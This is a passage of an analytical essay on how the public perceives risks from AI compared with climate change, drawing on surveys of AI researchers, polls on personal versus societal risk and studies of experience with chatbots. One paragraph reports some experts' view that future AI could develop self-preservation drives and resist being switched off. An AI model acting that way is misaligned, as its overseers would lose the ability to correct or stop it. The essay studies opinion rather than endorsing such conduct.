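Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed experiments in which Americans saw a discredited petition claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists denied that humans were changing the climate. In the larger experiment, with 755 people, those who saw the petition put scientific agreement at 63 percent, compared with 72 percent among those who hadn't. Their support for action was 0.2 points lower on a seven-point scale. This effect is small, but probably larger than the consensus message's effect on support for action across the 27 countries. But the petition also denied human-caused warming outright, so some people may have believed what it said about the climate without thinking much about how many scientists agreed.

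In an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen, suggesting that 80 percent of scientists agreed, instead of 98 percent, reduced support for environmental policies. Logemann and colleagues take this as a sign of how much harm a small minority of sceptics can do. That may be right, but 80 percent agreement is weaker evidence than 98 percent, so it should be somewhat less convincing. The experiment would show a mistake only if support fell by more than the evidence warranted.

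*Learning from and about scientists* (2024), based on a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that people learn about the traits of climate scientists, as well as about the climate, from consensus messages. If so, disagreement among AI researchers could make Carl doubt that any of them know what they are talking about, including those who say there is no danger.

### What AI researchers think

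The best-known survey is already old, having been conducted in 2023 by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. For one question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

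Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who expect doom. About 20,000 people were invited, and only about one in seven took part. If others declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried researchers were.

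O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, made a similar complaint, that asking for a probability hid how uncertain researchers were and left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In the summer of 2024, they asked researchers to say in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI. Of the answers from 4,260 respondents, about 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent, followed by misuse at 10 percent and misinformation at 9 percent.

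O'Donovan and colleagues took this as evidence that extinction gets too much attention. But "What one thing most worries you?" measures priority, as does Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might still be more worried about criminals using AI, which is already happening. The answers show that few researchers consider extinction the main problem with AI, but not that few take it seriously.

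*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a much smaller survey to look for the reasons behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,100 people who worked on AI or studied it at graduate level, and 111 responded. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent, since someone can think a danger deserves attention and also think that the people who talk about it most have exaggerated it.

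Field found that the experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives such as self-preservation, and so might resist being switched off. Experts who had never heard of ideas from AI safety research tended to see AI as a tool. For example, 41 percent of those who knew little about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always just turn off their AIs, compared with 15 percent of those who knew it well.

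Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but the link was weak in at least one case. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival, and familiarity with it accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also had participants read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and this hardly changed their views. Only 87 people reached that stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

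Climate scientists agree much more closely than AI researchers do. Većkalov and colleagues report 97 to 99.9 percent agreement in the peer-reviewed literature that humans are changing the climate. The 88 percent of surveyed IPCC authors who said that climate change is a crisis may be a closer comparison, because that is a judgment about how bad things are or will be. AI researchers have not agreed nearly as widely on anything about catastrophe, except perhaps that they should be concerned about it.

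It is also harder to say who the AI experts are. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* argued that AI researchers are probably the best choice but not a good one, because their job is to make progress on particular problems rather than to forecast the combined effects of that progress.

The disagreement among experts doesn't seem to be going away. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), written in August, argues that this disagreement contributes to the public's conflicted views and will probably last, partly because people already see humanlike traits in AI and feel threatened by them. A month later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. This is striking because they sell AI, but the opinion of a few executives doesn't show that researchers as a whole have moved closer to agreement.

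### Telling people what AI experts think

If the gateway belief model applied to AI as it does to climate change, communicators would want to tell people what experts think. An informal 2024 poll suggests that doing so could reduce concern.

In the main poll of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from AI Impacts, about 500 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each then read one of eleven arguments and gave the probability again. Overall, 20 percent of people raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, behind even a control argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

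This surprised the pollsters, because people who warn about AI constantly appeal to experts. But AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* shows that the argument put the median estimates of various expert groups between 0.4 and 5 percent. Before reading anything, poll respondents gave a median estimate of 11 percent and an average of 24 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is 11 percent, and then learns that the experts say 5 percent at most, has a good reason to lower her estimate. A commenter on the poll made the same point and suggested testing the opinions of individual experts who are more worried, such as Geoffrey Hinton.

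The poll covered eleven arguments and had 500 respondents, so only about 45 people can have read each argument. AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy," and the ranking of the arguments could easily change in a larger one.

A larger experiment tested whether learning expert opinion changes people's beliefs about another subject that nobody has observed. In *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life*, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) told 5,106 people, most of them well educated and interested in science, what share of experts believe in intelligent aliens. The participants had overestimated that share, and their own belief fell slightly after they learned it (d = −0.11), as it should have. Eldadi and colleagues call the small change resistance, but it may be reasonable, because scientists can't see aliens either.

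The public underestimates how strongly climate scientists agree, so telling people the actual level of agreement should raise concern, if it does anything. For AI, the public already seems more worried than researchers. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9 percent of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in an earlier survey. The comparisons are rough, since the surveys covered different countries and years, and the Americans in the AI Impacts poll weren't necessarily typical. But if they are right, accurately telling people what the median AI researcher thinks would tend to make them worry less about AI catastrophe.

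Communicators could look for a claim that researchers do agree on, such as Field's 77 percent who said that researchers should be concerned. Telling people this might raise their concern without misleading them, as long as communicators didn't imply that 77 percent expect a catastrophe. (They would also want a much better survey than one with 111 people.)

### A talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured what happened when people heard the arguments themselves. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI. After his 13-minute talk, he and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, talked for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. For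 example, he asked whether AI trained on human writing might be better placed to understand human values.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The median exaggerates the change. People picked from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and the researchers used the middle of each one, so the median could only move in large jumps. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

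The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023, though the instruction to assume that nobody intervenes probably raised it too. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No comparison group heard a different talk, and everyone answered straight afterwards, when they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The speaker was also one of the two people who reported the results.

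Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections. The experts may also have heard the arguments before, so there was less to change their minds. Only two experts lowered their estimates, which is weak evidence for any explanation.

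Nobody at the event tried to make AI catastrophe feel closer to the audience's own lives. The newcomers seem to have changed their minds because they heard arguments, as one would expect if they had thought the danger unlikely or had never thought about how likely it was. We can learn little about Carl from this, because he wouldn't have gone.

### Whether disagreement is a reason to worry less

Carl says he isn't going to worry about AI risk if the experts can't agree, and there is a good case for this. Climate scientists would hardly all agree that humans are warming the planet unless the evidence were strong, so their agreement gives Carl a reason to believe it even if he never looks at the evidence. AI researchers disagree about the danger, so their views give him much less reason to believe in it. If the danger were plain, he would expect most of the people who build AI to see it. AI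 Impacts, which takes the danger seriously, also concedes that to its knowledge none of the expert groups has shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

Suppose ten of Carl's plumbers inspect the boiler in Ruth's basement. Nine say it has a 1 percent chance of exploding this winter, and the tenth says 90 percent. The median is 1 percent, but the average is 9.9 percent. If Ruth thinks each plumber is equally likely to be right, she should use the average and worry about as much as if all ten had said 10 percent. It would be strange for her to leave the boiler on because the plumbers disagree.

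The researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed in a similar way, with a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Neither number would justify Carl in concluding that it won't happen.

He can question the tenth plumber, though. If this plumber predicts an explosion every winter, Ruth might give him a 1 percent chance of being right, which brings her estimate down to about 1.9 percent. If he is the only one who took the cover off, she should give him much more weight than the others. People who disagree about AI often disagree about which kind of plumber the safety researchers are. Defenders say the safety researchers have studied the danger, while many other researchers haven't heard of its basic ideas, and critics say people who choose to study a danger usually believed in it beforehand. Both are true, and Field's survey can't show which point matters more.

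The complaint that nobody can forecast this sort of thing also helps Carl less than he thinks. It counts against both the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero, and the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent. If Carl ignores them both, he is left with what he would have thought anyway. He might start with a very low probability, because people have long predicted the end of the world and it hasn't ended. Someone else might start higher, because nobody has ever built a machine more capable than its makers in every way. Neither starting point comes from the experts, so their disagreement can't be Carl's reason for choosing his.

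Carl can therefore reasonably worry less than he would if 97 percent of AI researchers expected a catastrophe, but he would be wrong to treat "nobody knows" as "almost certainly not." It is unclear how many people make this mistake, because none of these surveys asked people whether expert disagreement was the reason for their views. The public seems more worried than the researchers, so expert disagreement probably isn't the main reason AI ranks so low among the country's problems.

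Ruth would also want someone to take the cover off the boiler, especially because the plumbers disagree. If they had all said 1 percent, another inspection would probably be a waste of money. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) similarly argues that AI researchers who disagree about which dangers matter most can still agree on better ways to measure them, and that a major AI conference such as NeurIPS could organise this. It also points out that climate scientists disagreed vehemently before they reached a consensus through the IPCC. That took many years, and the people most worried about AI don't think there are that many left.

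## Risk to society and risk to oneself

People who accept that a danger is real and may come soon can still expect it to happen to somebody else. They are sometimes right, because some dangers fall mainly on other people. Shome and Marx thought Americans in 2007 were wrong to expect this of global warming, and surveys now find a similar pattern for AI.

### What the news changes

Tyler and Cook (1984), in *Mass media and judgments of risk*, tried to explain why studies of whether news reports change people's sense of risk had inconsistent results. They proposed the impersonal impact hypothesis, which holds that people judge how common or important a problem is in society separately from their own risk, and that news mainly affects the first judgment. Their three studies supported it.

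Suppose Ruth reads several stories about criminals who use AI to imitate people's voices and ask their relatives for money. She concludes that this kind of fraud is spreading across the country, but her estimate of her own risk doesn't rise. This pattern, called impersonal impact, needn't be an error, since she learns more about the country than about herself from stories about victims in other states.

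Optimism bias is the tendency to underestimate one's own risk. Researchers often call it unrealistic optimism when people believe, without good reason, that bad events are more likely to happen to others than to them. Ruth would show this bias if she wrongly believed she was harder to fool than the average person in Ohio, even if she had never read a story about fraud.

The third-person effect is people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. Ruth would show this effect if she expected the stories to frighten Carl but not her. This is a belief about how news affects people, and she could hold it whatever she thought about fraud.

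A survey that asks people once about the risk to themselves and to society can find a gap between their answers but can't show what caused it. Identifying impersonal impact requires measuring how both judgments change after people see the news, while identifying optimism bias requires showing that people underestimate their own risk.

### The pattern for climate change

Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues surveyed 1,068 adults in April 2026 for Yale and George Mason universities (*Climate Change in the American Mind*, 2026). Forty-five percent expected global warming to cause them a moderate amount or a great deal of harm. The share expecting that much harm was 49 percent for their families, 51 percent for their communities, 58 percent for people in the United States, 62 percent for people in developing countries and 68 percent for future generations. This order has barely changed since 2007.

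The gap was wider in a December 2025 poll of 1,126 citizens, reported in YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful to the world than to them personally*. Sixteen percent expected climate change to do a large amount of harm to them within 50 years, while 34 percent expected that much harm to the country and 41 percent to the world.

These answers don't show that anyone has underestimated their own risk. If climate change badly harms a third of Americans, everybody should agree that it will harm people in the United States, but only a third should agree that it will harm them personally. In the YouGov poll, 47 percent expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetime, which suggests that many people expect a catastrophe that won't do them much harm. They could be right, for example if they live in Ohio and are thinking of flooded coastal cities.

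### The pattern for AI

Clearer Thinking's study of 16 worries about AI, published in 2026, also compared people's concern for themselves with their concern for society. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that 35 percent of 403 Americans chose one of the two highest levels of concern about AI's effects on their own lives, and 55 percent did so for its effects on society. Forty-three percent were more concerned about society than about themselves, 54 percent were equally concerned, and 2.4 percent, about ten people, were more concerned about themselves. The average gap was about half a point, a tenth of the scale. Nearly all of it came from the 43 percent, so those people typically rated their concern for society only a little more than one point higher.

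People have a good reason to say they worry more about society than about themselves. Someone may think she is as likely to be harmed as everyone else and still worry more about society, because it includes her family and many other people as well as her. To worry more about herself, she would have to think she was unusually exposed or care very little about other people.

Clearer Thinking recruited its participants through an online platform, which may have affected how worried they seemed. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that people from a similar platform saw less risk in AI than a nationally representative sample did, even after adjusting for demographic differences. The gap between participants' answers about society and about themselves is probably more reliable than the levels of worry, since each person answered both questions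 and much larger surveys have found the gap too.

One of these is a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves. The gap was 11 points among people under 30 and 9 points among both those aged 30 to 49 and those aged 50 and over. If it came from older people expecting to have retired or died before the worst arrived, it should have been widest among them.

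The gap is much wider for jobs. In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Gallup's results are similar. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next decade, while *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete.

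| Survey | Harm | To themselves | To others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiserowitz and colleagues | Moderate or great harm from warming | 45% | 58% (people in the US) |
| YouGov | Large harm from climate change within 50 years | 16% | 34% (the US) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Negative effect of AI over 20 years | 31% | 40% (society) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Job losses from AI | 30% (own job, employed people) | 70% (job opportunities) |

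People therefore expect both climate change and AI to harm others more than themselves. The gap is proportionally widest for large climate harms and lost jobs, as one would expect if people thought these would hit some Americans hard and spare the rest. But the gap can disappear for other harms from AI. In the Pew survey, 71 percent expected AI to make their own personal information less secure.

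Quinnipiac's repeated questions allow a rough test of the impersonal impact hypothesis. Between April 2025 and March 2026, when AI was often in the news, the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent, and the share of employed people concerned about their own jobs rose from 21 to 30 percent. The first rose by more points, as the hypothesis predicts, but the second grew more in proportion. The questions also differ, since one asks for a prediction and the other asks about concern. And workers may have become more worried from watching AI do parts of their jobs rather than from the news.

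### Testing for optimism

Researchers can test for optimism bias more directly by asking people to estimate both their own risk and the average citizen's. In a representative sample, people's own risks average out to the average citizen's risk, so the two average estimates would match if everyone judged accurately.

A Polish survey came close to this test. In autumn 2025, researchers at SWPS University in Warsaw asked a representative sample of 1,029 Poles to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely AI was to harm various people's working or private lives in the coming months or years. According to SWPS University's *To nie mnie zastąpi AI* ("It's not me that AI will replace"), respondents rated the risk to themselves and those close to them 1.2 points lower than the risk to an average person in their town, 2.4 points lower than the risk to the average citizen of their country, and 3.7 points lower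 than the risk to the average person in the world. Age, education and employment made no clear difference to the pattern.

These gaps are small. Women's estimates were almost 5 points higher than men's, a larger difference than the one between people's estimates for themselves and for a stranger on the other side of the world. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me*, an English summary, describes the pattern as clear and consistent but does not give its size.

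The wording may have hidden a larger gap, though. The first question asked about harm to the respondent "or" their family and friends. If AI had a 20 percent chance of harming each of five people, independently, it would have a 67 percent chance of harming at least one of them. People who took the question literally should therefore have given a much higher number for their own circle than for a single average citizen, but the respondents gave a slightly lower one. Either most of them ignored the wording and gave a general impression, or their optimism about their own circle was much greater than the 2.4-point gap.

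The survey also can't show which estimate was wrong. SWPS University's researchers think people protect their sense of security by assuming that harm will fall on others. But people might judge their own risk accurately and overestimate everyone else's, which could happen if news stories mostly raised their estimate of the danger to society. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed American adults in which only about 3 percent had lost a job to AI. This suggests that most workers who felt safe in the past few years were right to. However, the poll left out anyone who lost a job to AI and hasn't found another, and AI may threaten many more jobs in the next few years than in the last few.

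Most workers can be safer than average. Suppose AI will eliminate 10 percent of jobs within ten years, and that a tenth of workers have a 55 percent chance of losing theirs while everyone else has a 5 percent chance. Nine in ten workers would then be right to think they are safer than the average worker. Carl's plumbers are probably among them, but Ruth, who keeps the books, may well be in the high-risk tenth. If she is, and she still thinks she is safer than average, she is showing optimism bias. A poll that only counts how many people feel safe can't be used to distinguish her mistake from the plumbers' accurate judgment.

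It is easier to tell whether people underestimate their own risk when they are compared with their peers. *Other People's Problems*, presented at a conference in August 2026, describes surveys of people in the music industry and of undergraduates. The music workers judged how likely AI was to threaten their own jobs and those of others in the industry, and the students judged the threat to their own and their classmates' academic skills. The researchers expected both groups to see themselves as less at risk than their peers, which they call "comparative AI optimism". Early results supported this, but they were still collecting data. Some people who feel safer may be right, such as students who rarely use chatbots.

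### When everyone shares the danger

No occupation protects a person from human extinction. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within twenty years, and a 90 percent chance that she would otherwise still be alive at the end of that period. If extinction comes during those years, she is at least 90 percent likely to be alive when it does. Her own chance of dying in it is therefore between 9 percent (0.10 × 0.90) and 10 percent, assuming that the other things that might kill her are unrelated to whether AI does. If she says that her own risk of being killed by AI is 1 percent, at least one of her estimates must be wrong.

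An 85-year-old, who will probably die of something else within twenty years, can without contradiction give a much lower figure for her own risk than for society's, particularly if she expects extinction towards the end of the period.

A quarter of the Americans in YouGov's climate poll thought it likely that climate change would cause human extinction, while only 16 percent expected large harm to themselves. But only the question about personal harm had a time limit, so a person can consistently expect extinction without expecting to be greatly harmed within that time.

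The arithmetic also applies only to extinction, not to other AI catastrophes. If Ruth sees a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would kill one person in ten, that implies a personal risk of about 1 percent, and she might reasonably think that living far from a big city lowers it further. It is even harder to say how a permanent loss of human control would affect a bookkeeper in Ohio.

Pointing out the inconsistency wouldn't necessarily make Ruth more worried. She could raise her estimate of her own risk to 9 percent, but she could also decide that 1 percent was right and lower her estimate for humanity to match. She might have thought harder about her own chances than about humanity's, and then the second correction would be better. None of these surveys asked the same people for both probabilities with the same deadline, so they can't show how common this inconsistency is.

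### Laws and personal precautions

Judgments about risk to society and risk to oneself might lead to different kinds of action. Regulation protects everybody, so people who think society is in danger have a reason to support it even if they feel safe. Retraining, moving house or agreeing on a family password to guard against voice scams protects only a few people, so there is less reason to do these things unless one feels personally at risk.

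The climate evidence fits this only partly. Some of the studies that van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed suggest that people don't need to feel in personal danger to support action. In the survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues, 13 percent had considered moving to avoid the effects of warming, far fewer than the 45 percent who expected it to harm them, but moving is expensive. In the meta-analysis by Langlais and colleagues, feeling close to climate change was more strongly related to efforts to limit it than to efforts to cope with it. If feeling personally threatened mainly led people to protect themselves, one would expect the reverse, though the comparison isn't exact because closeness covers more than personal risk.

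Many people who don't fear for their own jobs want stricter rules for AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74 percent of adults said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, while 69 percent of employed people had little or no concern about their own jobs. If the 74 percent figure also holds for employed people, at least 43 percent of them must hold both views. They could still have personal reasons for wanting regulation, such as the worries about personal information that Pew found.

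Studies of why people support AI regulation haven't separated perceived risk to society from perceived risk to oneself well. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a question about whether AI was an opportunity or a risk "to human society" but no matching question about the respondent. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, describes work by Bullock and colleagues in which people's perceptions of AI's risks and their trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems predicted support both for slowing AI down and for stricter measures such as banning data centres. In the European data behind *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), one of the best predictors of support for new laws was whether people thought existing EU rules were adequate, a judgment they could make without feeling threatened by AI.

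Researchers at SWPS University warn that seeing AI as other people's problem could make Poles slower to learn new skills and less willing to support public measures such as retraining programmes, but they measured neither effect. The effect on learning is plausible. American polls give some reason to doubt the effect on public support, since far more Americans support regulation than fear for their own jobs.

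Even believing that everyone is in danger doesn't seem to make AI much of a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So about 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with about 5 or 6 percent of everyone else.

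Some of the people who expected extinction may never have thought of it as a risk to themselves. Seeing the personal risk might matter more for signing petitions or voting than for telling a pollster they support regulation. This may be one reason messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Researchers could check by asking people to estimate the chance of extinction within twenty years, having half of them work out their own risk from that estimate, and then offering everyone a petition to sign. They would also need to ask for the extinction estimate again afterwards, in case people had lowered it.

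## Learning from experience: extreme weather and chatbots

Weber thought that people learn to worry about a danger mostly by living through it. Suppose the creek behind Ruth's house floods her basement. Before, she had only seen floods on the news. Now she knows which photographs she lost and what her insurance didn't cover, and the next time it rains hard she will check the creek. Experience is supposed to raise concern by making a danger concrete and leaving a memory that comes back on its own.

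Climate change is giving more people experiences like this. People experience AI far more often, since about four in five American adults use it in a typical month. But what Ruth can learn from an experience depends on what it is an example of. A flooded basement is a small example of the harm that climate scientists warn about. When a chatbot helps her write a polite reminder to a customer who hasn't paid, she learns that chatbots can write letters, which people who fear an AI catastrophe don't doubt.

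### Why rare events go unseen

Psychologists who study decisions from experience compare two ways of learning about a risk. Some people read the odds of a gamble, while others press a button as many times as they like, see what they would have won or lost each time, and then decide whether to play for real. People who read the odds tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, and people who press the button tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. Weber worked on some of this research and drew on it in her 2006 paper.

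Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the button causes a loss 1 percent of the time and each person presses it twenty times. The chance of never seeing a loss is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. Another 17 percent of people would see exactly one loss and, judging by what they saw, would put the risk at 5 percent. The average estimate across everyone would be correct, at 1 percent. But in a vote on whether to disconnect the button, more than four fifths of the voters would never have seen it cause a loss. A person would have to press it 69 times to have an even chance of seeing at least one.

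People also give more weight to recent events, so they usually underestimate the risk of rare disasters but may overestimate it just after one happens. Sambrook, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research on weather in *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs in Shaping Climate Change*. According to a summary by the Climate Advocacy Lab, they concluded that rare weather events probably have little effect on people's judgments unless the events are recent, and that even recent ones may have little effect on people who firmly reject climate change.

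Nobody can have lived through human extinction, so people's experience contains no examples of it, whether the risk is one in a million or one in three. They can learn from experience only about smaller events that might be related to it, and they then have to judge how closely related those events are.

### Heatwaves, floods and fires

Researchers often find that experiencing extreme weather has little or no effect on people's concern about climate change. If experience raises concern anywhere, it should do so here, since Ruth lived through a disaster and had to carry buckets up the stairs, while people in the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues only had to imagine one. Inside Climate News' *Many People Aren't Connecting the Dots Between Climate Change and Extreme Weather* describes a 2019 review of 73 papers with mixed results, partly because researchers measured experience in different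 ways. It also describes a 2024 study in which, among kinds of extreme weather, only fires had a significant effect on people's views of climate change, and that effect was small.

Sansone (2026), in *Come Rain or Shine*, used a large British survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. Some of them were interviewed within 30 days of extraordinary heat in their neighbourhood, and Sansone compared their answers with their own answers at other times. The timing was close to random because survey staff don't schedule interviews around the weather. Extreme heat raised an index of climate beliefs by about 3 percent of its average. The index averages ten yes-or-no items, so the effect is roughly equivalent to one person in six changing one answer. Hot spells of three days or more had larger effects, and cold snaps had no clear effect. The increase disappeared within two or three months.

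Sansone also studied people who experienced many hot spells over about six years. Climate concern was rising across Britain, but it rose about 2 points less, on a 100-point scale, among people with the most hot spells than among similar people with none. The effect was strongest among homeowners and people who were already concerned, so Sansone suggests that people with a lot to lose play down the danger to avoid anxiety. This result is less secure than the short-run one because concern rose by about 5 points in both groups before statistical adjustment, and Sansone acknowledges that political changes in the years around the Brexit vote may have varied by area.

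If the effect is real, it may have a simpler cause. Sansone defined extreme heat relative to what was normal for the place and month. The largest anomaly was a day in May when the temperature reached 25.6 °C on South Harris, a Scottish island where the usual figure for the month is under 12 °C. Many islanders probably enjoyed the warmth. A day like that is evidence of a changing climate, but it gives people little experience of the harm that climate change is expected to do.

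Extreme weather also appears to affect public opinion partly through news coverage. *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern* (Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak, 2026) combines temperature records with surveys of about 620,000 people and 1.2 million online news articles from 22 European countries. Unusual heat led to more news about climate change, especially when it coincided with a major climate conference. After national outlets covered climate change more, more people named it as one of the two most important issues facing the European Union, but coverage in regional outlets made no detectable difference. Peisker and colleagues call this answer concern, but it measures how people prioritize the issue. The finding also suggests that people who never felt the heat can respond to it, which matters for AI because very few people will personally witness an AI system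 doing something dangerous.

### Blaming the weather on climate change

Ruth can learn about climate change from her flood only if she thinks the two are connected. Carl's basement flooded on the same night, but he blames the county for not clearing the culvert, so he learned about the county instead of climate change.

In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) asked 71,922 people in 68 countries how much climate change had worsened droughts, heatwaves, wildfires, heavy rain, floods and storms in their country over recent decades. The average answer was 3.8 on a five-point scale, so most people made the connection to some degree. Those who made it more strongly gave more support to climate policies such as carbon taxes and renewable energy.

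Exposure mattered much less. The team estimated the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather. For five of them, this share didn't predict support for climate policy. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but neither link remained after the researchers controlled for land area and the general level of belief in climate change.

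These results are weaker evidence against an effect of experience than they look. Cologna and colleagues didn't know where in a country each person lived, so they would have counted Ruth, whose photographs were ruined, as no more exposed to floods than someone in a dry part of Arizona. Almost everybody in every country had also been through heatwaves and heavy rain, which left few unexposed people for comparison.

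Doubt could explain the link between attribution and support, as it could the link between distance and inaction, since people like Carl are unlikely to blame a flood on climate change. Attribution also didn't consistently strengthen the link between exposure and support. For heatwaves and tropical cyclones, the link was stronger among people who blamed climate change. For floods, droughts and wildfires, it was stronger among people who didn't, perhaps because those who did already supported the policies and their support couldn't rise much further.

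Sansone's short-run results also suggest that experience can raise concern among some doubters. After extreme heat, concern rose most among people who got their news from right-leaning outlets, who were less concerned to begin with. Left-leaning audiences showed no detectable change. However, the increase was temporary, and a reader of a right-leaning British newspaper isn't necessarily as sceptical as Carl.

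### What people learn from chatbots

In February and March 2026, 42 percent of American adults expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, according to *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. When the centre asked again in June and July, the overall figure was 39 percent, but the full tables show that it varied a lot with how often people had used AI in the past month.

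| Use of AI in the past month | Expected a negative impact, February–March | Expected a negative impact, June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 46% | 54% |
| Once to a few times | 47% | 40% |
| Many times or almost every day | 34% | 29% |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the summer gap remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. When they considered both use and how much people had heard about AI, only use predicted a less negative outlook. So the gap isn't simply due to frequent users knowing more about AI from the news.

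In the summer survey, heavy users were less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm education (31 percent versus 49 percent), but about as likely to expect harm to jobs (57 versus 58 percent) and privacy (69 versus 68 percent). This is what one would expect if people were learning from what they had seen. Someone who has watched a chatbot explain fractions to her son has some evidence about AI in education, but she hasn't seen what the company does with the conversation or whether her employer plans to replace staff with AI.

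The Annenberg questions weren't about catastrophe. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) comes a little closer. It reports a May 2024 survey that asked 1,330 American adults how worried they were about eight possible developments, from AI-generated election fakes to robots becoming conscious. People with more experience of tools such as ChatGPT were less worried (by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale) and much more supportive of developing AI (by 0.86 points), even after controlling for trust in science and views on innovation.

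None of this shows that using AI reassures people, because people choose whether to use it. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, or just dislikes it, has a reason to stay away. The Annenberg figures may show this happening. Between spring and summer the share of non-users rose from 16 to 21 percent, and the gap in pessimism between non-users and heavy users rose from 12 to 25 points, yet the average outlook of the 1,241 people interviewed both times hardly changed. If some pessimistic occasional users stopped using AI, non-users would have become more pessimistic on average, and the remaining users less so, without anybody changing their opinion. The centre's tables don't show who moved from one group to another.

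### Experiments with chatbot use

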